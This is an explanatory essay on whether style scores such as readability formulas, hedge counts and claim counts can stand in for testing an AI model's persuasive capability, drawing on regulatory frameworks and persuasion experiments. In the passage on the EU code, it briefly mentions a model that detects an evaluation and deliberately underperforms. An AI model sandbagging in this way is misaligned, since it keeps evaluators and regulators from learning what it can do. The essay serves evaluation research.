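# Can the style of an AI system's output reveal a dangerous capability? The case of persuasion

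## Why anyone would judge a capability from style

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text that can change what people believe. Before releasing a new model, the largest developers test it for dangerous capabilities, abilities that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Several developers now count persuasion as a dangerous capability. Someone, perhaps an engineer at the company, an outside auditor or a regulator, then has to decide whether a model is persuasive enough to need extra safeguards.

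The obvious test is to let the model talk to people and see whether they change their minds, but this is expensive and slow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, needed 76,977 participants to study 19 models on 707 political issues. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations of a model. A developer that releases a new version every month or two would spend much of the year testing.

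Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that high-risk forms of persuasion would be difficult or unethical to test on people. A researcher can pay volunteers to argue with a chatbot about taxes, but can't try to persuade them to hand over their savings or join a violent movement just to measure how often it works.

Analysing text costs almost nothing by comparison, because a program can count the words per sentence or the hedging words in a million messages without recruiting any readers. The hope is that some such count rises and falls with a model's ability to persuade. An official could then screen a model using a sample of its writing and run experiments only in doubtful cases.

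### The basic terms

A *stylistic feature*, such as average sentence length, is a property that someone can compute from a text alone, without observing any reader.

A *capability* is what a system can bring about when someone sets it up and instructs it to. A *propensity* is how readily a system does something when it has the chance, including whether it refuses. A locksmith has the capability to open a stranger's front door, but most locksmiths have a low propensity to do so for a burglar.

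A *proxy* is a measure that people use in place of the quantity they care about, the *target*, because the proxy is cheaper or faster to obtain. An employer who sorts applicants by exam grades is using grades as a proxy for how well each applicant would do the job. For persuasion, the target is the effect of a system's messages on people.

A sample of text records only what a model did on one occasion, so it can reflect the model's propensity rather than its capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran fifteen models through automated persuasion tests. In one, each model had to write paragraphs that would convince another language model of a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the falsehood instead of defending it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%. These figures don't show how well it would persuade people.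 A style score computed over all of that output would mostly describe the corrections and reveal little about what the model could do for a user who got past its reluctance.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Dementaviciute and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to their decision-making. It includes rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning. Deception, which means causing someone to hold false beliefs, is one way to manipulate.

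Official usage differs a little. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the published file of the same EU chapter, defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It also covers a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms, which doesn't involve winning an argument.

These distinctions make manipulation hard to measure. An experiment that measures how far people's opinions moved gives the same result for an honest argument and an equally persuasive dishonest one. A large effect therefore shows that a model is persuasive, but calling it manipulative requires examining how it persuaded people. Regulators still care about persuasive power itself, because whoever controls a model's instructions can use it. Language models already match or exceed human experts in some persuasion studies,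 and one operator can run a model in a huge number of conversations at once, each adapted to the person in it. Official documents focus mostly on political harms: influence operations, election interference, and pressure on people who make high-stakes decisions.

### Who treats persuasion as a risk

The EU code is voluntary. Providers of the most advanced models can sign it as a way of complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Signatories commit to assessing four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Commission describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the audience is a whole population or a few powerful decision-makers. It lists persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual as the means, and gives particular weight to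 conversations with many turns and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. The code lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a dangerous capability, separately from propensities such as a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways.

For the full assessment before release, the code requires rigorous evaluations, run with enough effort to bring out what a determined misuser could get from the model. Between full assessments, developers may run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that need not meet this standard. They may also use lightweight benchmarks as part of a case that a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, which can exempt the new model from an independent external evaluation. Developers would be most tempted to use an easily computed text-based score in these two places, though neither provision mentions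 style.

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks severe risks, OpenAI graded persuasion on a scale from "low" to "critical", alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion as a tracked category. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares developers' policies, lists the remaining categories as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

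OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them called for society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi quoted this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it entirely unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk category.

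OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published to show how its practices line up with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework sets out tiers of severity for cyber offence, weapons threats and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing before release.

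Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025, and a company representative described new evaluations that include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April 2026 version, sets the threshold at a model whose conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations, so much that severe additional harm could reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind also labels its threshold exploratory.

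In a July 2026 summary, Anthropic listed the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The list does not include manipulation, which appears instead in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, a policy that exists to comply with the California law and other regulation.

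OpenAI and Anthropic now cover manipulation in the documents written for regulators, but not in the policies they wrote for their own purposes. Only Google DeepMind has it in its main framework. This probably makes an easy measure more appealing, since companies have to report on a risk for which two of them call their own methods exploratory.

### How an experiment puts a number on persuasion

The design Google DeepMind (2026) uses to study manipulation is a good guide to the general method. Researchers first record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, called explicit and non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure the attitude again, give participants an opportunity to act on it, survey them and debrief them. Debriefing normally means explaining the study's real purpose.

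Random assignment is what allows a causal reading. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end comes from the treatment or from chance. The *persuasive effect* is that difference:

effect = average final attitude in the treated group − average final attitude in the control group

Suppose participants rate their agreement with a congestion charge from 0 to 100, and both groups start at an average of 47. After a conversation with the model, the treated group averages 55. The control group, which talked about something else, averages 48. The treated group rose by 8 points, but people's answers drift by about a point when they are asked twice, so the effect is 7 points. Researchers call these percentage points and use the same unit for actions. If 12% of the treated group signs a petition and 9% of the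 control group does, the effect is 3 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training aimed at persuasion raised models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and that better prompts raised it by as much as 27%. These are relative increases, which are easy to confuse with percentage points. If a model originally moved people by 8 percentage points, a 51% increase would bring that to about 12, a gain of about 4 points.

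The need for so many participants follows from how much people differ. A standard rule of thumb for the number required in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers (their typical spread around the average) and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to be able to detect. The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a spread of 25 points, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,100 people per group, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 10,000. Using the starting attitudes helps. If they correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, the requirement falls by a factor of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and 1,100 becomes about 400. But a regulator usually wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than an old one, and that difference may well be smaller than the effect of either.

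The result also depends on the instructions, the topic, the audience, the length of the conversation and what the control group did. A weak prompt can make a highly persuasive model look harmless, so OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Three claims inside the word "proxy"

Developers and regulators use the word "proxy" freely. OpenAI says its pre-release tests measure proxies for whether a model has reached a new tier of risk, and the European Commission wants evaluation results that can serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside the test. Even the randomised experiment is a proxy for what would happen in an actual campaign. A stylistic feature would be a proxy for the result of that experiment, which puts it one step further from the campaign. Someone who calls a stylistic feature a proxy for persuasion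 could be making any of three claims.

One is that *the feature correlates with the effect*, meaning that models or messages that score higher on the feature also tend to be more persuasive. To check this, researchers need to measure both the feature and the effect for many models or messages, and be clear about which of the two they are comparing. A feature could separate weak models from strong ones and still be useless for ranking the strong ones, which are the ones regulators worry about. It could also identify the more persuasive of two messages by the same model without showing which of two models is more persuasive.

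A stronger claim is that *changing the feature changes the effect*. A correlation can exist without this. For example, more capable models might write longer sentences and also choose better arguments, with only the arguments persuading people. Shortening the sentences would then not change the effect. Researchers can test the claim by deliberately varying the feature, holding the rest of the message as constant as possible, and randomly assigning people to the versions. Isolating one feature is difficult because, for instance, an editor who adds factual claims to a message usually makes it longer too. A feature can also add to persuasion without correlating with it across models, if other differences between the models mask its effect.

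The remaining claim is that *the link survives when people have a reason to break it*. Once a regulator publishes a threshold, a developer close to it gains by lowering the score, and the easiest way to do that may leave the model just as persuasive. Someone running a covert influence campaign has the same reason to disguise the text. Even a feature that helps cause persuasion could stop being a reliable sign of it if the model can switch to other ways of persuading. Data collected before anyone had such a reason cannot settle the question, so someone has to try to beat the measure and then test the altered messages on people again.

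What kind of link a stylistic feature needs to have with persuasiveness depends on how the feature will be used. A laboratory privately deciding which of its own models to test first needs only a correlation. A developer who hopes to make a model less persuasive by editing its style needs the feature to be a cause of persuasiveness. A regulator who writes a numerical threshold into a public rule needs the link to hold even when companies and users try to get around the rule. Style may be good enough evidence for one of these uses but not another, and some features may be better evidence than others.

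## How a text is turned into a style score

To score a text for style, someone chooses a feature and writes a rule for computing it. Some rules need only the text's characters, such as spaces and full stops, which a program can count. Others need a list of words, a grammatical analysis of each sentence, or a language model that can recognise a factual claim. Shallow features describe the surface of a text, and deeper ones depend more on its meaning.

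### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read, usually from the length of its sentences and words. Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, developed the best-known one in the 1940s. His Reading Ease score, as Flesch explains it in *How to Write Plain English*, is

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The first ratio, the average sentence length, stands in for grammatical complexity, since long sentences tend to contain more subordinate clauses. The ratio of syllables to words stands in for difficult vocabulary. The constant 206.835 puts most ordinary prose between 0 and 100, where a higher score means an easier text. Flesch gives average scores of 92 for comics, 52 for *Time*, 39 for the *New York Times*, 10 for a standard car insurance policy and minus 6 for the US tax code. He sets 60 as the minimum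 for plain English.

The US Navy wanted a version that gave a school grade directly. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, produced what people now call the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The inputs are the same, but here a higher number means a harder text. A result of 8 means the text should suit an American eighth-grader, who is about 13.

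A passage with 100 words, 160 syllables and 4 sentences has a Reading Ease of 206.835 − 25.375 − 135.36, or about 46, which is college level on Flesch's scale. Now suppose an editor adds six full stops without changing any words.

| | 4 sentences | 10 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words per sentence | 25 | 10 |
| Syllables per word | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reading Ease | 46.1 | 61.3 |
| Grade Level | 13.0 | 7.2 |

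The passage now scores as plain English instead of college reading, though its meaning hasn't changed. To gain the same 15 points through vocabulary, the editor would have to cut 18 syllables from the 100 words. Flesch recommended the easier method to writers who wanted a better score, telling them to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing."

The two formulas can also rank two texts in opposite orders, because Reading Ease gives relatively more weight to long words. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 63 on Reading Ease and 10.7 on Grade Level. A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 59 and 8.0. The text with longer sentences is therefore easier according to Reading Ease but harder according to Grade Level.

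Other formulas estimate vocabulary difficulty differently. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) describes the Automated Readability Index, which uses characters per word instead of syllables, and the Dale-Chall score, which uses the share of difficult words.

### Whether the scores match what readers experience

The weights in these formulas come from regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that make the inputs best predict a measured outcome. For the original Flesch formula, the outcome was how well schoolchildren answered questions about a passage.

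In 1974, Kincaid and colleagues tested 531 enlisted Navy personnel on 18 passages from Navy training manuals. Every fifth word was missing, and the sailors had to fill the gaps. They also took a standard school test that measured their reading level. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half the sailors who read at that level filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The regression then predicted these grades from sentence and word length.

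The fit was moderate. Two closely related formulas that the team fitted to the same passages explained 54% and 58% of the variation in difficulty. Kincaid and colleagues put the accuracy of readability formulas at about one grade, but the new Flesch formula missed by much more on some of their own passages. A passage about making rope required a reading level of 16.1, but the formula gave it 11.8. One about when to salute required only 5.8, but the formula gave it 9.3, presumably because sailors already knew about saluting.

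So the formulas carry some information about comprehension, at least across texts of very different difficulty and for readers like those in the original tests. Recent studies have tested them on harder tasks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 plain-language summaries of scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the others. On the usual scale, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, Grade Level correlated with the ratings at 0.16 and Reading Ease at 0.29. The best formula, Dale-Chall, reached 0.37. With only 60 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.16 runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.40, so the order of the formulas is uncertain, but none of them predicted the ratings well.

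For example, raters gave one summary in the set, about acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, but most formulas put it at college level or harder. The long medical words raised its difficulty score, and the formulas did not account for the summary's explanation that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease".

Cachola and colleagues also had five language models rate the summaries. The models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.45 to 0.56, higher than any formula's scores did. Current systems write differently from GPT-3, so the exact figures may not hold for their prose, but a formula that doesn't account for explanations will presumably give the wrong score to any writer who explains things well.

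Ratings are still opinions formed after reading a text. Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read would be better than children's test answers, but that nobody had such data. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) collected some for *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. They tracked the eyes of 638 adults reading news articles, with each paragraph shown either in its original form or as simplified by language teachers. Native speakers read the simplified versions about 12 milliseconds per word faster, and other readers about 32 milliseconds faster. The researchers then checked whether larger improvements in a readability score went with larger improvements in reading, measured by less time on each word, more skipped words and fewer backward glances.

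The traditional formulas, two commercial systems that schools use, and language models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 all predicted the improvement poorly, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Simple properties of words predicted it as well or better. The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable each word is given the words before it.

The language models' failure here is consistent with their better results on the summaries. Raters of a scientific summary can consider how much background it requires, whereas the eye-tracking comparison holds the content fixed and isolates the style. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues instead compared paragraphs on different subjects, the traditional formulas looked better. Readability formulas therefore partly measure the topic, so a fair comparison of two AI models' scores requires both to have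 written about the same things.

### Word lists

Another family of features comes from counting the words on a list. Researchers interested in confidence count the *conviction markers*: hedges such as "perhaps", which lower the expressed certainty, boosters such as "clearly", which raise it, and maximizers such as "completely", which raise it as far as it will go. They usually divide by the length of the text:

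density = 100 × (matches ÷ words)

Calculating the score is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which words to count. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, lists 57 hedges, including "usually", "often" and "suggests". *Who Flips?* (2026), which studies how language models change their answers under counterargument, includes words of contrast in its list, such as "but", "while" and "however". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses only a short list of words that express uncertainty about a proposition, such as "might" and "unclear".

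Consider this sentence of 17 words: "The tax may be unpopular, but it would clearly raise money, while the alternative is usually worse."

| Word list | Hedges found | Per 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* | may | 5.9 |
| *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* | may, usually | 11.8 |
| *Who Flips?* | may, but, while | 17.6 |

The highest count is three times the lowest, for the same sentence and supposedly the same feature. Saying that one model "hedges twice as much" as another means little if researchers measured the two models with different lists.

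The score also depends on how words are matched. *Who Flips?* searches for strings of letters, so it also finds "but" inside "distribution" and "thus", one of its confidence words, inside "enthusiasm". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* matches whole words and ignores a marker if a negation appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confidence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* doesn't account for how a word is used in its sentence, so a hedge in a quotation counts as the author's own.

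Many common words have several uses. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than language models did, and used fewer maximizers. The result for boosters was less consistent. The study attributes this to its word list, which includes "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well", words that sometimes strengthen a claim but often serve another purpose.

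Lists for emotion work the same way. *Persuasion Index* (2026) counts anxious, angry, sad and positive words using LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories. The paper adds its own intensity scale, from "catastrophic" at the top to "really", "very" and "quite" at the bottom. "Quite" is also on the hedge list in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, so the same word can make a text score as more intense in one study and more cautious in another.

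### Vectors of grammatical features

A researcher can compute hundreds of features for each text and then check which ones differ, rather than choosing one feature in advance. The result for each text is a vector, here a long row of numbers. *StyloMetrix* (Okulska, Stetsenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a free program of the same name that works this way. The program first runs a parser, which labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. Hand-written rules then pick out the words that fit a pattern, such as verbs in the passive voice or adjectives in the comparative. The program counts the matches and adjusts the count for text length, so that long and short texts can be compared. It can also list every word that each rule matched, so a person can check the result.

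A parser's mistakes affect the style score. In "The new tax funds local buses", the word "funds" is a verb. A parser that treats "tax funds" as a compound noun will count three nouns instead of two in a six-word sentence. One such mistake hardly matters in a long text, but a writer whose style regularly causes them will get a consistently distorted score.

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, used StyloMetrix to compute 196 features for English persuasive texts by people and by language models. With that many features, about 10 would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if there were no real differences. They also report effect sizes, which helps because these measure how large each difference is. They looked only at persuasive texts and did not try to separate features of persuasion from general differences between human and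 AI writing, so a large difference in their data could just reflect whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Other collections mix shallow and deep features. The CLEAR pipeline (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) has 57 metrics: 14 for vocabulary, 15 for sentence structure, 22 for meaning, 2 for overall effect and 4 for the parts of an argument. Huber and Niklaus used it to study what language models change when asked to improve an argument, mostly in student essays. The larger models lowered the reading-ease scores, which suggests harder texts. But on the longer texts, a parser that maps how the parts of an argument relate found simpler structures, which Huber and Niklaus take as a sign of easier reading. A regulator checking whether the models had simplified the arguments would therefore get opposite results from two features in the same pipeline.

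In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) computed 301 linguistic features for human and AI contributions to an online debating forum. One of the largest differences was in the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which was lower for the language models. This ratio is known to fall as a text gets longer, because writers reuse words like "the" and "is". When texts differ in length, part of the difference in their ratios may therefore come from length rather than vocabulary.

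### Features that depend on content

To identify whether a sentence supports an argument or states a checkable fact, researchers train a model on examples that people have labelled, or give instructions to a general language model, because word lists can't identify these properties. Dönmez and colleagues added 27 such scores to their linguistic features, including how well an argument justifies its claims and how respectful it is towards others.

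CLEAR includes a classifier that labels each sentence as a major claim, a claim, a premise or none of these. It labels 77% of English sentences and 65% of German sentences correctly. CLEAR's persuasiveness score comes from an *automated judge*, a language model prompted to rate the text, so the score doesn't measure how an audience reacts.

The *claim count* is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, and it is the content feature that matters most for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the claims in each message, and then added them up. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages.

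Deciding what counts as one claim takes judgement. "The scheme, which began in 2019, cut traffic by a fifth and paid for 40 new buses" could be one claim because it is one sentence, three if a reader counts the date, the traffic and the buses separately, or four if the reader also separates the number of buses from how they were funded. One reader might count "traffic has got much worse" as a claim, while another might leave it out as too vague to check.

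### Whether two counters get the same number

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when the same person, another person or another tool repeats it. Validity is whether the measurement captures what its users think it does. A bathroom scale that always shows 5 kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

Even counting syllables was once unreliable. Kincaid and colleagues cite a study in which repeated hand calculations of Reading Ease correlated at only 0.79. Repeated scores on the Automated Readability Index, whose inputs a modified typewriter could count, correlated at 0.99.

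A program gives the same count every time, but two programs may follow different rules. Flesch counts a complete statement as a sentence even if it ends in a semicolon, colon or dash. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* counts only full stops, question marks and exclamation marks as sentence endings, and excludes the full stops in 32 abbreviations, such as "fig" and "prof". Suppose two of the four sentences in the 100-word passage each contain a semicolon between complete statements. The passage then has six sentences and a score of about 55 under Flesch's rule, but four sentences and a score of 46 under the stricter rule.

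Poor reliability also hides real relationships. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the feature × reliability of the outcome)

If a feature's true correlation with attitude change were 0.50, but the feature measure had a reliability of 0.79 and the attitude measure 0.80, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.40. A low observed correlation may therefore reflect careless counting of the feature as well as a weak link between the feature and attitude change.

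Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages and averaged their counts. The averages correlated with GPT-4o's counts at 0.87 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90). A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated how accurate the claims were, and its ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.84. This is good agreement for a task with so much room for judgement, and it makes the claim count usable for comparing large groups of conversations.

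The correlation is weaker evidence that an individual score is accurate, because it doesn't show whether one counter consistently finds more claims than the other. If GPT-4o had found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message, the correlation would still have been 1. That wouldn't matter to researchers who only want to know which of two models makes more claims, but a rule with a limit of, say, ten claims could give different verdicts depending on who counted.

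The choice of messages probably raised the agreement too. The researchers picked messages spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims, whereas the average across all their messages was about 0.7. People and models can more easily agree on which messages have more claims when some have none and others have ten. If the spread were half as wide and the errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.87 would drop to about 0.66. The real drop may be smaller, since there is less to miscount in a message with few claims. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes most random errors, but it doesn't correct a tendency to count too many or too few claims.

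All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well the count works on other writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses claim counts to compare AI with human persuaders. For that comparison to be fair, the counter must work equally well on a person's hurried typing and a model's tidy paragraphs. If it missed more claims in the human text, it would exaggerate the difference between AI and human persuaders.

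### What a deeper feature costs

Anyone can improve a text's Reading Ease score by adding full stops, or remove hedges by deleting "perhaps", without changing the argument. Kincaid and colleagues warned in 1975 that cutting sentences in two was fairly simple, though they thought word length was much harder to manipulate. A language model can now shorten both sentences and words on request. Cachola and colleagues cite earlier work in which small edits improved readability scores without making summaries much easier to read.

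Changing a text's claim count usually means adding or removing something a reader would notice. This makes the count a more promising sign of persuasiveness than sentence length, but its users must also trust the model that does the counting. If GPT-4o tends to miss implied claims, a model that persuades by insinuation will score lower than one that states its claims openly. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer counter could also change every model's score, even if the conversations stayed the same. A regulator who wanted to compare this year's models with last year's would have to keep using the old counter or recount the claims in the old conversations with the new one.

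## Readability, confident wording and other surface features as predictors of persuasion

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a delta (Δ) to replies that change their minds. The forum therefore contains thousands of arguments and a record of which ones changed the poster's mind.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a collection of these discussions from 2016 to see which features of a reply are associated with success. The analysis covered 3,016 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success (successes divided by failures) change with each feature while the other features stay the same. An odds ratio of 1.15 means 15% higher odds, and a ratio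 of 1 means no relationship. They repeated the analysis with verdicts from eight language models instructed to play the original poster.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Novel content | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Formatting | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
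| Words like "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Definitive wording means words such as "certainly" and "nothing", and formatting means bullet points or numbered lists. A reply scores higher on novel content when it shares less vocabulary with the post, leaving out common words like "the".

### What a small odds ratio is worth

When a regression combines features as different as word counts and links, researchers usually rescale them first, so that each odds ratio describes a rise of one standard deviation. If that was done here, the odds ratios in the table can be converted into probabilities. The sample was designed so that half the replies succeeded, so an average reply has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 51.6% for a reply with wording one standard deviation more definitive than average, and 59.4% for a reply one standard deviation longer than average.

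A rough calculation shows how well one such feature would sort individual replies into successes and failures. If the feature follows a bell curve in both groups, then with the best cut-off

share sorted correctly ≈ Φ(ln(odds ratio) ÷ 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For definitive wording this gives 51.3%. Someone who called the more definitive half of 1,000 replies persuasive would be right about 513 times, and someone tossing a coin would be right about 500 times. Length alone gives 57.6%. Length, links, novelty, definitive wording and formatting together give about 58.7% if they are independent of each other, so the other four features add only about one point to length.

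Usually far fewer than half of messages succeed. If 5% of replies succeeded, a reply with wording one standard deviation more definitive would have a 5.3% chance of success, and a reply one standard deviation longer would have a 7.2% chance. With about 6,000 replies, even a relationship this weak can be statistically significant.

The true relationships may be a little stronger than measured, because a reply that persuaded the poster only after further discussion can count as a failure in these data. This makes successful and failed replies look more alike than they are. The relationships are still correlations, and a writer's knowledge of the subject could explain both the style and the success.

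Style is a much better predictor of who wrote a reply than of how persuasive it is. Dönmez and colleagues used linguistic and argument-quality features to distinguish AI replies from human ones on the same forum with over 98% accuracy. So if the AI messages in a mixture of human and AI text are more persuasive, every feature that marks AI authorship will correlate with persuasion, whether or not it influences readers.

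The language models in the Reddit comparison agreed only slightly with people about which replies succeeded, and they responded differently to the features. Replies with novel content did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the post's wording did better with the models. Definitive wording made no detectable difference to the models, and replies full of "we" and "our" did worse with them but not with people. A developer who tuned a style score on language models' reactions would therefore reward replies for echoing the reader, even though such replies tended to fail with people.

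The evidence on formatting is less convincing. Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to it because only the models' result was statistically significant. But the two odds ratios are nearly identical, and the models' figure is based on eight sets of verdicts instead of one, so a small effect can reach significance more easily.

### Readability

Readable text is plausibly more persuasive because text that takes less effort to process tends to feel more pleasant and hold attention better. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, reviewed studies that link easier text to greater persuasion, then checked whether AI arguments fit the pattern.

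The data came from an Anthropic experiment that measured how much written arguments changed people's agreement with a claim. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, persuaded people about as well as human writers did, but its arguments were harder to read. Their average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.3, compared with 12.2 for the human ones. Three extra words per sentence would produce roughly that gap. Claude's vocabulary was also more varied.

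The easier text was no more persuasive, which counts against ranking persuaders by readability. This doesn't show that readability has no effect, and Carrasco-Farré warns against reading the result as causal. Claude also used more moral language, which may have made up for its harder sentences. Readability depended on the prompt too, since Claude's arguments were about as readable as the human ones when it was told to act as an expert in persuasion.

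A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, human and AI persuaders chatted with people answering quiz questions. The average readability grade was 8.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.1 for DeepSeek v3 and 3.5 for the humans, and Claude was also the most persuasive. The study suggests that sophisticated language may signal expertise. But the human persuaders wrote only 14 words per question on average, and one opened with "I finally know the answer!! Its true". A low grade in such a chat mostly reflects hurried typing. The study also didn't test whether the grade predicted success.

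The same readability formula gave a score of 13.3 to one Claude model, which wrote arguments of about 250 words, and 8.2 to another, which wrote chat messages. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the format. A readability threshold that a regulator set using essays would be meaningless for chats.

### The confound of length

Length was the strongest predictor on Reddit, and many other features change along with it. A longer reply has more room for a link, a list or a second argument. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that prompting a model for a different persuasive style can also change how much it writes. A difference in persuasiveness between emotional and logical messages may therefore be due to their length.

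Statistical adjustment for length helps only if the groups overlap in length. In the quiz, Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders, or roughly 620 more words over ten questions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* estimates that word count, considered alone, accounted for 6.5 points of Claude's advantage, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 12. Since the whole advantage was 7.6 points, length might explain nearly all of it or none. The data provide little evidence of how a terse Claude or a very talkative human would have done.

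Researchers can test the effect of length by controlling it directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* limited some AI persuaders to human writing speed, so they wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294. This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, and it only tied with coached elite debaters. The restriction also reduced the number of factual claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word count.

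Even if length does make a message more persuasive, it would be a poor test of capability, because anyone can ask a model for shorter or longer messages.

### When researchers assign the tone at random

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested style directly by randomly assigning 360 people to eight versions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and raised money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The researchers told the chatbot to keep every reply under 50 words, so length could not differ much. After three minutes of chat, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

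Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions. The pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05). An authoritative tone had no detectable effect on donations.

That last result is weak evidence about confident wording, because the authoritative chatbots barely sounded more confident. Genç and colleagues had told them to avoid "I", ask no questions and use fewer words like "perhaps". In test conversations, the authoritative and submissive versions differed reliably only in how often they used words like "I" and "me". They did not differ significantly on a measure of expressed certainty. When a separate group of people tried to identify the tone, 59% got it right, compared with 89% for optimism and pessimism.

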